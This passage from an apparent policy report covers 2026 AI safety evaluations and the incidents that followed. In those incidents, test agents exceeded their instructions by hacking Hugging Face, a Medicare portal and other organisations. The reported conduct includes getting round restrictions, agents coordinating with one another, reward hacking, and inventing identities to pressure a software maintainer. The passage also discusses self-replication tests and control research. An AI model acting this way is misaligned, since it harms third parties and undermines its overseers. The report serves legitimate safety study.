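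Odds are the number of successes divided by the number of failures, so 4.7 times the odds does not mean that 4.7 times as many people succeeded. If a fifth of the internet group had succeeded, for example, their odds would have been 0.25. Multiplying by 4.7 gives odds of 1.175, or a success rate of 54%, which would still be considerable uplift.

But writing good instructions is different from carrying them out. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, could carry out work in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The researchers randomly assigned them to two groups. One group could use the internet but no AI tools. The other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the developers' filters against dangerous requests.

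The trial ran from June to August 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions. Participants had safety training and a four-hour introduction to using language models. They then worked alone, with goals but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The core sequence was growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus of a kind used to carry genes into cells. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group each one came from.

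Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference is far too small to show that AI made people worse, and the trial found no statistically significant benefit from AI on any single task. Cell culture came closest, with 68.8% succeeding with AI and 55.3% without. People with AI who finished this task did so about six days sooner, by the researchers' measure of average completion time.

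Very few people in either group finished the whole sequence, so the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. After seeing the results, they pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. At 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group had also got that far.

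Chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap between this trial and the institute's result. The two studies probably measured different things. If AI had multiplied the odds of completing the core sequence by 4.7, about 25% of the AI group should have finished, but the trial's estimate allows for at most about 17%. The bottom of the institute's interval, 2.8, would give about 16%, just within that limit.

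A person can copy a good plan from a model, but must still learn to keep cells alive and to see when something has gone wrong. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, probably because video shows manual techniques better than text does. Novices may also miss a wrong answer or not know what to ask next, while the experts who write test questions phrase them in precise technical terms. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded a picture for a model to examine.

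The models' own mistakes also mattered. When participants had to assemble DNA, the models frequently suggested wrong sequences and materials. This fits AISI's computer-based tests, in which models could retrieve the pieces of a DNA design but struggled to put together a complete one.

AISI says that in its internal laboratory studies, novices who used a model more were more likely to succeed, whereas Hong and colleagues found no clear relationship, although their estimate was too imprecise to rule one out. Neither result is much evidence about whether using a model more helped, because novices may ask more questions either when an experiment is going well or when they are stuck.

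The trial left out much of what a real attacker would have to do, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. The tasks were simplified and participants did not have to join the steps into a full project, so completing every step would not have shown that somebody could make a weapon. On the other hand, the models tested are now more than a year old, and participants had four hours of training in how to use them. Skilled scientists, who might gain more, took no part. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund the trial and had a seat on its advisory board, but the researchers registered their main analysis in advance and did not let funders control the design.

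The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn novices into capable virologists within eight weeks, though it does not rule out a modest benefit. It should make governments cautious about treating a model's high score on biology questions as a measure of danger.

### Tasks related to self-replication

When ARC tested GPT-4 in 2023, the model was ineffective at making money and copying itself. The UK institute later created RepliBench, which breaks the problem into smaller tasks. They cover obtaining a model's weights, getting computing power, copying the model onto a new machine and staying there. One task is to pass the identity checks that a financial service requires.

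The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of the 20 RepliBench evaluations. By summer 2025, two frontier models had exceeded 60%. Models improved similarly at ordinary software work, where their success rate on programming tasks that would take a person at least an hour rose from under 5% in late 2023 to over 40% by mid-2025.

AISI cautions that the tasks are simplified versions of real actions, and that a model that passes them might fail at the real thing. To copy itself on the open internet, a system would have to complete several actions in a row without anyone noticing, and the institute thought in 2025 that models at the time were unlikely to manage this. The average success rate on separate tasks can easily overstate the chance of completing the whole sequence. A system with a 60% chance of passing each of four independent stages would pass all four only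 13% of the time.

Models scored highest on the early stages, such as obtaining money and computing power, and lower on copying themselves and keeping access to the new machine. The last stages may therefore limit whether a model can complete the whole process, which an average score would not show.

These tests measure only one part of the risk of loss of control. An evaluator tells the model to attempt the task, so a success shows that it could do part of what self-replication requires, not that it would try without being told to. By December 2025 the institute had seen no evidence of models attempting to replicate spontaneously.

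### Persuasion

For persuasion, researchers can measure the effect on people directly. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and almost 19,000 conversations. Several of the researchers work at the UK institute, which funded the study.

In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then chatted by text, typically for about 14 minutes, with a person or an AI system that tried to persuade them, and rated their agreement again. The researchers did not tell them whether their partner was a person or an AI system. A control group chatted with an AI system about something non-political, so that the researchers could subtract any change not caused by persuasion.

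The human debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, could prepare for about eight hours on full pay, and could win up to £1,000. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations each.

| Human persuaders | Change in opinion compared with control (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
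| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. They did slightly better afterwards, but the improvement could have been due to chance.

Speed and volume seem to explain most of AI's advantage in persuasion. The AI systems wrote an average of 294 words per reply, almost instantly, whereas the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI systems write at human length and speed, their lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Checkable factual claims per conversation also fell, from about 37 to about 12. Groups that made more claims tended to be more persuasive.

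Inaccurate claims were linked to persuasion about as strongly as accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell when a partner was giving them false information. AISI had already found that instructing models to pack conversations with facts made them more persuasive and less accurate.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children after the conversation. Compared with the control group, people who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more and people who talked to canvassers gave 6.6 pence more. The AI's effect was more than three times as large, but that ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' effect could plausibly have been anywhere between 1.5 and 11.6 pence. The 14.7 pence difference between the two effects is more reliable.

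The team contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and that of human persuaders from 7.3 points to 0.4, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. When they offered the donors a new £1 bonus, they found no remaining effect from either AI or human persuaders.

One conversation has a large effect at first and a small one later. It is unknown whether the effects of repeated conversations would add up. The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers, and few voters will spend 14 minutes arguing with an unknown account. The chat software prevented anyone from pasting in text and stopped the human persuaders from typing while they waited for a reply. These limits made the comparison more controlled but may have made the human persuaders slower than they would be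 at work. A friend or a family doctor might be more persuasive than any of the strangers in the study.

### Capability, likelihood and harm

None of these results is an estimate of risk. A simple way to see what is missing is to write the expected harm from deliberate attacks as a product:

$$\text{expected harm} = N \times p \times D$$

Here $N$ is the number of serious attempts in a year, $p$ is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and $D$ is the average damage from a successful attempt. A capability evaluation gives some information about $p$ under test conditions, but almost none about $N$ or $D$.

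In a hypothetical case, ten groups a year attempt some attack and each has a 1% chance of success, so the expected number of successes is 0.1 a year. If AI makes each group 1.4 times as likely to succeed, that number rises to 0.14. If 40 more groups also decide the attack is worth trying because of AI, it rises to 0.7. A modest gain in capability could go with a much larger change in risk, or with hardly any if few people want to do harm.

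The number of people who can access a capability therefore matters. RAND argues that the technical barrier for novices is falling quickly, partly because AI agents can write and run attack programs on demand. Access also depends on how soon freely downloadable models catch up with closed ones. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) found that two downloadable models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Safeguards on closed models can delay misuse. AISI had found a way round them in every system it tested, although some had become much harder to defeat.

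For loss of control, $N$ depends on how often a system does something harmful that nobody asked for. Evaluators measure this with a different sort of test, giving a model an ordinary job and watching what it does. The institute ran one in September 2026 and found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models. A very capable model with no such tendency could be safer than a weaker one that often exceeds its instructions.

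The damage from an attack depends largely on how well the target is protected. A company that installs security updates promptly and keeps backups will lose less. Defenders can use the same models as attackers, and AISI notes that defenders have reported significant advances in finding software flaws. Better models might even make well-run networks safer while putting neglected ones at greater risk.

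Political information is the only area where researchers have measured something close to all three quantities. Experiments show that models can change opinions. In a survey of nearly 2,500 British voters, 32% of chatbot users had used AI to research election topics in the week before the 2024 general election, equivalent to about 13% of eligible voters. To look for harm, AISI compared people who used AI to learn about political issues with people who searched the internet. Both groups came to believe more true statements and fewer false ones, by almost exactly the same amount. Other studies have found worse effects. The chatbots in this experiment were answering questions, whereas a campaign could instruct the same models to persuade.

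## 2026: AI agents breach real systems and governments revise their budgets

### Canada's June strategy puts adoption first

By the spring of 2026 the UK institute had shown that frontier models could attack undefended networks, but Canada's new national plan mostly aimed to get more people using AI. On 4 June Mark Carney launched a five-year strategy called AI for All. The Prime Minister of Canada (2026) described the country as one of the slowest to adopt AI at scale and set a target of raising adoption from just over 12% to 60% by 2034. He also aimed to add C$200 billion in economic growth and create 250,000 AI-related jobs within five years.

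The Canadian institute received an extra C$50 million, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2026), a briefing for a minister facing questions in Parliament. In 2024, the government had promised the same amount over five years. The note also lists C$700 million, 14 times as much, to give small and medium-sized businesses cheaper computing power. The strategy reportedly totals C$2.3 billion, although neither the launch announcement nor the note gives that figure. Most of the other measures concern training, business adoption, computing and Canadian AI companies.

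Officials wanted the institute to track emerging risks, do more technical research and evaluate models. The kind of evaluation they meant is not entirely clear. Carney promised "transparent evaluations of AI models", which suggests the institute would publish its methods or results. The briefing note refers to "transparency evaluations", which could instead mean checking how open developers are about their models.

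Canada provided the safety money mainly to build public trust, which was also its main reason for founding the institute. The Government of Canada's *Minister Solomon highlights Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) grouped "national AI safety capabilities" with privacy law, online safety and the security of government computers, and stated that "trust makes adoption possible". The Canadian Press's *5 things you need to know about Canada's new AI strategy* (2026) called the strategy "light on timelines and details".

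The break-ins by AI agents in the second half of the year cannot explain Canada's decision, because the public first heard of one on 16 July, six weeks after the strategy's launch. The strategy also drew on consultations from 2025, when the government received more than 11,000 submissions. Claude Mythos Preview's test results had been public since April and could have influenced ministers, but Carney did not mention them in his announcement.

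### OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. On 16 July the company disclosed that someone had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models were responsible.

The models had been taking a test of hacking ability called ExploitGym on computers that OpenAI meant to keep off the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explained that the test's 898 tasks included 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved. Agents stuck on these tasks rarely gave up. They got round the restrictions, left messages for one another and searched other companies' systems for answers. No person had told them to attack Hugging Face, but they ran their own code on dozens of servers there and obtained some private data.

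The attack did not help the agents cheat. Most already had the answer the test required, but they had read about the test online and believed it also checked how they had found the answer. OpenAI's version did not check this, so days of further hacking did not change their scores.

OpenAI linked its agents to the intrusion on 20 July, a day after one of its own security alerts. On 26 August it published a technical report, and the independent research groups METR and Redwood Research published a separate analysis. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI had asked the two groups to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July.

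That limit matters because some of the clearest warnings came earlier. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but the leaders who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July did not understand how serious this was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded from the technical report that the company had missed several signs and failed to act on others. The public account of those weeks comes mainly from OpenAI, which had an interest in how it was told.

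The agents' motives are harder to establish than their actions. OpenAI said they had no malicious intent and were only trying to solve the test. Fortune (2026) reported that Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, agreed that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". But OpenAI's published records show that some agents identified a problem. One described the attack in its reasoning as "arguably unauthorized", then continued in order to get the solution.

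The agents' lack of malice is not very reassuring. They attacked a company to pass an exam, which fits Russell's warning about badly specified goals. OpenAI also found that similar cheating had become more common during the training of one of the models, and that the training had sometimes rewarded it. The company thought this might have contributed to the breach.

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". It delayed some training of its most advanced models, restricted internet access further and spent more on monitoring what models write in their reasoning.

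### Anthropic and the UK institute find similar behaviour

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to start searching its own records on 23 July, and by the following day it had found three break-ins. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations in six of the 141,006 test runs reviewed. The earliest cases dated from April. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything, so the break-ins might have stayed unknown without the review.

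Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. This was wrong because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, which helped run the tests. The models therefore treated real systems as part of the exercise. In the most serious case, they obtained passwords and reached a database containing several hundred rows of an organisation's data. In another, a model published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems before the hosting website removed it about an hour later.

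The three models behaved differently when they encountered signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest, continued. Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the real internet but then reasoned that it was in a simulation after all. An experimental model, the newest of the three, concluded that its target was real and stopped. Anthropic found this somewhat encouraging but warned that three isolated incidents were not a controlled comparison.

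Anthropic judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That fairly describes the open internet connection, and a person given the same false information might also have attacked the wrong computer. The description fits Opus 4.7's behaviour less well, because the model continued after identifying its target as a real company. Anthropic was still discussing an independent review with METR when it published its account.

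By then the UK institute was investigating its own tests. On 28 July its security staff noticed unusual data leaving a research system and stopped the exercise within about an hour. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, describes 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs. Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for two.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented identities and used them to press one of the maintainers to approve the code. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed, but wrote that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow".

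Nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 (about 21%) included such behaviour. This rate is a poor guide to how often the model would act this way elsewhere, because the runs were not independent. Most of the actions belonged to one long sequence, and some agents found and reused accounts that earlier agents had left behind.

AISI accepted part of the blame. Its staff had run the test with internet access and without misuse filters, as usual, but had relied on general security monitoring instead of watching the test as it ran. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not finish the task within the rules. But agents also broke the rules in some runs where they had everything they needed. AISI could not say to what extent the agents believed the people they were deceiving were fictional.

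The law firm Pinsent Masons noted that some commentators had wondered whether the companies' disclosures were a stunt to show off powerful products. The UK institute's report makes this harder to believe, because the institute is a public body that found the behaviour itself and had to admit its own mistakes to report it. Although the institute benefits when ministers take such risks seriously, it has no models to sell.

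All of these incidents happened during tests of hacking ability, with some of the usual safeguards missing. They are good evidence that capable agents can go beyond their instructions in those conditions. More worrying evidence, from ordinary tasks, emerged in September.

### An agent gets into an Australian health website

On 18 June an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines requested data from a statistics website run for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the site rejected the request. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the agent then got round the site's blocks and reached aggregate health statistics and the names of internal files. OpenAI and the Australian government said they had found no sign of access to patients' records.

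OpenAI discovered the breach on 11 August, while reviewing the behaviour of models in training. It did not tell the government until 10 September, and then only by emailing a general address for reporting security flaws, which staff checked once a day, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public two weeks later. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) described it as possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

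Albanese criticised OpenAI for the delay, but his government had not detected the intrusion. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) later drew on emails and texts that showed delays in Canberra too.

The total number of affected websites is uncertain. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, said at first that contact with three other government sites had been "entirely normal". One of them belonged to the New South Wales crime statistics bureau, and by November the state's premier, Chris Minns, had said that an OpenAI agent had got into a research database at the bureau.

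In October Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary committee in Sydney that the company should have done better. He said it now monitored models in real time during tests, which had allowed it to warn New South Wales within 48 hours about another case of unauthorised access. Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the same hearing that his company had searched hundreds of millions of records and found no similar cases on Australian sites. The committee had no independent way to confirm either company's checks.

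On 21 September, Australia joined more than 20 other countries, including Singapore, in backing a call by the leaders of Finland and Norway for control of frontier AI models. The call did not commit its backers to a research budget. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* reported that Albanese's government used the breach to strengthen its case for joining.

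### Britain spends more on security

On 24 October, four days before its annual budget, the British government announced new money for AI. Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026) put the package at around £600 million, while *Budget Bytes*, an analysis by the technology industry's trade association, techUK, put it at more than £700 million. techUK's total is higher because it includes a £60 million fund that Reuters did not list and £20 million more for research contracts.

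| Item | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| AI Biosecurity Lab | £100 million | Using AI to detect biological threats |
| Other biosecurity work | £65 million | Countermeasures against pathogens |
| UK institute | £120 million | Addition to its existing budget |
| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre | £70 million | Cyber defence |
| National Cyber Shield | £60 million | First phase of a national system of cyber defence |
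| Sovereign AI Fund | £60 million | Investment in British robotics, autonomous systems and manufacturing |
| Research and procurement contracts | £60 million to £80 million | Paying British firms to solve problems for government |
| AI Pathfinder Fund | £60 million | AI projects across government |
| Regional mayors | £30 million | Local AI projects |
| AI Economics Institute | £23 million | Research on AI's economic effects |
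| Chip design academy | £18 million to £20 million | Training |
| Challenge prize | £15 million | AI for public services, starting with health care |

The first five items total £415 million, but only some of that is for AI safety research. A laboratory that uses AI to spot a new virus would be useful even if no model had ever helped anyone make one, and better protection for power stations works against human hackers as well as AI agents. The £120 million for the UK institute is the item most directly concerned with frontier systems.

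That sum is twice the £60 million a year the institute had been expecting. If ministers spread the new money evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, the institute's yearly budget would rise to £100 million, more than reversing the cut it had faced.

The government justified the funding on grounds of both protection and growth, as British ministers had done since 2023. According to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, officials wrote that AI's economic benefits would "only be realised if our critical infrastructure, public services and businesses are resilient". Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, spoke of "staying ahead of emerging threats, from cyberattacks to biological risks".

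OpenAI and Anthropic offered the biosecurity programme up to £200 million in credits for running their models, more than the £165 million the government was providing in cash. But credits can't pay biologists' salaries, and supplying them probably costs the companies less than the advertised price. They also make a national security programme partly dependent on two companies whose models the UK institute has to test. Google DeepMind and Basecamp Research, a London company that applies AI to biology, promised other help.

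AFP linked the package to the summer's security incidents, and the timing makes some influence likely. But several parts of the package have a longer history. Britain had already announced £1 billion for national biosecurity centres in its 2025 security strategy, according to the UK Government's *Network of National Biosecurity Centres*. None of the year's break-ins involved biology, so they are a weak explanation for the package's largest item.

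The National Cyber Shield also came before the break-ins. At a conference in Glasgow in the spring, Dan Jarvis, the security minister, said the government was "laying the groundwork" for it and asked AI companies to help. Computer Weekly reported that he was speaking after Anthropic had held back Claude Mythos from general release because it could find software flaws. At the same time, the UK Government promised £90 million to help smaller businesses defend themselves. Ministers were therefore worried about what models could do before anyone knew that agents were attacking real companies.

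The incidents are more likely to have affected the UK institute's funding. They showed that models could act against real people without being told to, and the institute had discovered some of this behaviour itself. Its own report also listed expensive improvements it needed to make, including live monitoring and tighter network controls. However, techUK had already asked for the institute's budget to be increased, and ministers did not name any incident in the statement that AFP quoted. The evidence supports the view that the break-ins contributed to the decision, but not that they caused it.

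### The US centre stays small

The companies whose agents broke into these systems are American, but the American body that tests frontier models changed little in size. By November it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) and had a budget of about $10 million a year, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). That matches the maximum Congress had set for the 2026 financial year. In October, Britain added about $160 million to its own institute's funding, about 16 times CAISSI's annual budget.

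The centre also had no permanent leader. The government hired a director in April and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of NIST was running the centre as well as his own agency. The centre had stopped publishing its assessments of AI systems, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Its staff may have kept testing models in private, but outside researchers could no longer check or build on the results. OpenAI was among those asking policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

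Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics feared that political appointees might alter or suppress findings that embarrassed the industry. Others thought that being closer to the President could bring the centre more influence and perhaps a larger budget. Both views were predictions, since the arrangement was only weeks old and nobody had officially described it.

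The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre. It promised "continued U.S. leadership" in the technology and pointed to other steps by President Trump, who had formally created a Super Intelligence Force and asked his council of science and technology advisers for a report on risks. Trump had appointed Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead the force. In September, Trump had asked the leading AI companies to carry out "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary agreement.

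The incidents influenced American policy. Trump sought the agreement after reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control, and he made several of the other changes after an Anthropic engineer resigned and warned publicly about the dangers of AI. But these changes relied on companies and the national security agencies, and the centre's budget did not change. The administration had not explained how it would check that companies kept their promises.

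Companies can hire outside evaluators instead of relying on government testing, and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have promoted this. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights organisation, asked what role government testing would then have. One answer is that government testers can be more independent, since a developer can limit what a private evaluator sees or stop using it. The US centre was only partly independent in this way, because developers also chose whether to give it access to their models.

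Some technical work also remained unfinished. Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to evaluate AI agents, told the Associated Press that earlier tests measured only whether an agent had reached the right result, such as a correctly booked flight. Such a test would miss any harm the agent did along the way. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney made the same point about Australia to the Straits Times after the Medicare breach.

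### Australia responds with a regulator

The link between an incident and a decision is much more direct in Australia, where the government commissioned a rapid review in September because of the Medicare breach. On 10 November Albanese accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations and announced that Australia would create an AI safety regulator, as AAP's *AI safety watchdog to be set up after Medicare breach* (2026) reported.

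The regulator would be able to impose "significant penalties", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* adds that it would evaluate models independently, and that companies that reported problems promptly could expect some protection from punishment. This protection is sensible because OpenAI found the Medicare breach by examining its own records, and a law that punished every disclosure would give companies a reason not to look for problems.

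Officials would also consider making it a crime to fail to prevent serious harm by an AI system. Existing criminal law often depends on what a person knew or intended, which is hard to apply when an agent acts on its own. The new offence would focus on whether the company had taken proper precautions. Police had not opened an investigation into the Medicare breach because nobody had formally reported a crime.

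Infobae noted that the government's statement gave no deadlines or penalties and did not define when a model was out of control. According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), the recommendation was only to "consider" compulsory incident reporting, although news reports described it as settled. Services Australia, which ran the breached website, took part in the review. The government did not publish the findings, so outsiders could not judge how critical the review had been of the government's own failures.

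Ministers reacted so strongly because they were alarmed that a commercial AI system had ignored a refusal from a government website during routine research, and that its developer had taken a month to tell them after finding out. The damage does not explain their reaction, since Marles called the impact of the Medicare incident "relatively minor", whereas a 2022 data breach at the telecoms company Optus had affected 9.5 million customers.

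Australia had announced a safety institute in November 2025 and created an Office of AI in July 2026 to oversee national standards, both before the government knew about the breach. The incident gave ministers a reason to add compulsory powers to their plans. Its effect on research was less obvious. Experts called for more money and staff for the institute and the Office of AI, but the November announcements covered rules, reporting and enforcement.

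The government expected to finish its national AI standards by the end of 2026. In September Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister responsible for the digital economy, had said he wanted to introduce legislation by then and pass it in early 2027.

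## Which risks national programmes chose to study

Governments had chosen most of their safety research topics before AI agents broke into real systems in 2026, and their choices differed widely. The UK institute mainly studies attacks and loss of control. Canada's grants largely fund research on misinformation, bias and how AI behaves in ordinary use, while the US centre concentrates on national security.

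The table compares six programmes as they stood in late 2026. "Priority" marks a risk that a programme names as a main subject or has funded several times, and "some" marks a risk that is a smaller part of its work. A dash means neither the programme's stated aims nor its published project descriptions clearly include the risk.

| Programme | Cyber | Chemical and biological | Loss of control | Misinformation and manipulation | Bias and privacy | Effects on society |
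|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute's own research | Priority | Priority | Priority | Priority | Some, on privacy | Priority |
| UK systemic safety grants | Some | – | Some | Some | Some, on privacy | Priority |
| Alignment Project (led by the UK) | – | – | Priority | – | – | – |
| CIFAR's safety programme (Canada) | An aim, but no project | – | Priority | Priority | Priority | Priority |
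| US centre | Priority | Priority | – | Some, on foreign propaganda | – | – |
| EU AI Office | Priority | Priority | Priority | Priority | Some | Some |

### The UK institute's own research

The UK AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, from May 2025, sets out six areas of risk:

- cyber misuse
- dual-use science, meaning scientific abilities that could also help someone make a weapon
- criminal misuse, such as fraud
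- autonomous systems, which covers loss of control
- societal resilience, or what happens when many people and organisations come to depend on AI
- human influence, including persuasion, deception and emotional attachment to chatbots

The institute chose these risks by considering whether each could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, whether the most advanced AI made it worse, and whether a government body was well placed to work on it. The focus on the most advanced AI probably helps explain why bias is not among them. Discrimination can be severe and widespread, but a cheap, old program for sorting job applications can discriminate as badly as a frontier model.

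Security agencies strongly influence this work. The institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre to identify possible cyberattacks, and with the Home Office and the police to identify possible crimes. It also keeps some of its research secret. The agenda gives no details about dual-use science, so outsiders can't judge how well the institute studies one of its most serious subjects, though its published work gives a partial view. In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute's *Blog* reported a test of whether developers can make a downloadable protein model safer by removing dangerous material from its training data. The method worked and did little damage to the model's other abilities, but further training could restore what the developers had left out.

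The institute began its work on crime with a simple evaluation. Staff wrote requests for help with offences such as embezzlement, reworded them many times and put them to several models. Another model then graded each response as a refusal, an insubstantial answer or a substantial one. This measured whether a model would answer, but not whether its answer would make someone more capable of committing the offence, so the institute planned to compare people who had a model with people who had only internet search.

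The UK AI Security Institute studies loss of control using fault tree analysis, a method from the nuclear and aviation industries. An analyst starts with an accident, such as a model copying itself out of a developer's computers, and works backwards through everything that would have to go wrong first. Researchers can then test whether models have the abilities that those steps require. In a job advertisement for a new team on AI agents, the institute wrote that models of how loss of control might happen were far less developed than those for cyber, chemical and biological risks.

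The work on society began in 2025, mostly with collecting evidence. Staff have since analysed 177,000 tools that AI agents use and run a pilot study of productivity with the government's Future of Work Unit. None of the titles on the institute's blog, which go back to February 2024, is about bias or discrimination.

### British grants for workplaces and public services

The UK AI Security Institute pays outside researchers to study some harms that its own teams do not. In April 2025 its *Strengthening AI Resilience* announced 20 systemic safety grants of up to £200,000 each, or at most £4 million in total. More than 300 teams had applied.

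The projects are closer to everyday life than the institute's own tests. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, are studying how AI-generated falsehoods could worsen public disorder after a security incident. A team from Southampton, London and Queensland is assessing models that can work out where a photograph was taken, which threatens privacy. The Health and Safety Executive, which regulates workplaces, and a partner organisation are studying AI in hazardous industries. Other teams are studying clinical software, judges' decisions, and wearable devices such as smart glasses.

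Three of the public grants concern how AI agents compete or cooperate with each other, including one on agents that run telecommunications networks. Delaney and colleagues had found that leading companies published little on interactions between AI systems and had little commercial reason to do more.

The institute's next scheme, the £5 million Challenge Fund, followed its own agenda more closely. In *UK Gov Launches £5M Challenge Fund to Strengthen AI Security*, Turner described the fund's focus as areas critical to national security. The UK AI Security Institute's *Grants* page said that proposals on other subjects were welcome but that the institute was most interested in its own priorities.

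### The Alignment Project

In March 2025 the UK AI Security Institute warned in *How we’re addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* that AI's abilities were advancing much faster than methods for making it safe. Its alignment team wrote in a LessWrong post that no known technical method would stay reliable for systems beyond artificial general intelligence.

The British government's main response was the Alignment Project, an international fund it launched on 30 July 2025 with more than £15 million. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million and was supporting 60 projects in eight countries, according to DSIT's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Grants range from £50,000 to £1 million.

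The UK AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* lists two problems for applicants to choose from. One is how to prevent AI systems from doing dangerous things even if they try to, which researchers call control, and the other is how to design systems that do not try to do dangerous things.

To turn these into manageable questions, the alignment team drafts the argument a developer would have to make to show that a system is safe. It looks for steps that nobody can yet support and tries to restate each one as a problem in an established field, such as theoretical computer science. The fund therefore seeks mathematicians, economists and cognitive scientists as well as AI specialists. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* (2026), the first round attracted more than 800 applications from 42 countries. Reviewers shortlisted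 101, and about one in 13 applicants received money.

LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio founded, won a grant for a system it calls Scientist AI. The web text that models learn from includes flattery and lies as well as facts, so LawZero wants its system to track where information came from and how far to trust it. An ordinary model might accept a forum post's claim that a medicine is dangerous, whereas Scientist AI is meant to learn only that somebody made the claim.

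One part of the system proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, so that it judges claims without pursuing goals and has less reason to deceive anyone.

Readable messages are useful only if they reflect what the two parts actually compute, and a checker might share the proposer's mistakes if both learned from similar data. The commercial problem may be harder, because companies want AI that acts. Bengio's partial answer is a related project, with Canadian funding, to build a monitor that would watch over other AI agents. Delaney and colleagues found that companies were neglecting "safe by design" systems, among other subjects.

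**Failures too rare to see in a test.** Bei Jiang, a statistician at the University of Alberta, is working on a problem that affects nearly every safety evaluation. A model that fails once in a million uses will probably pass an ordinary test, but if people use it a billion times a day it will fail a thousand times a day. Suppose that each test is independent and the model fails with probability $p$. The number of tests $n$ that gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure is

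$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

An evaluator would need to run about three million tests to be reasonably sure of seeing a failure that occurs once in a million tests. The break-ins that Anthropic found in its records occurred in six of 141,006 test runs. At that rate, about 70,000 runs would be enough.

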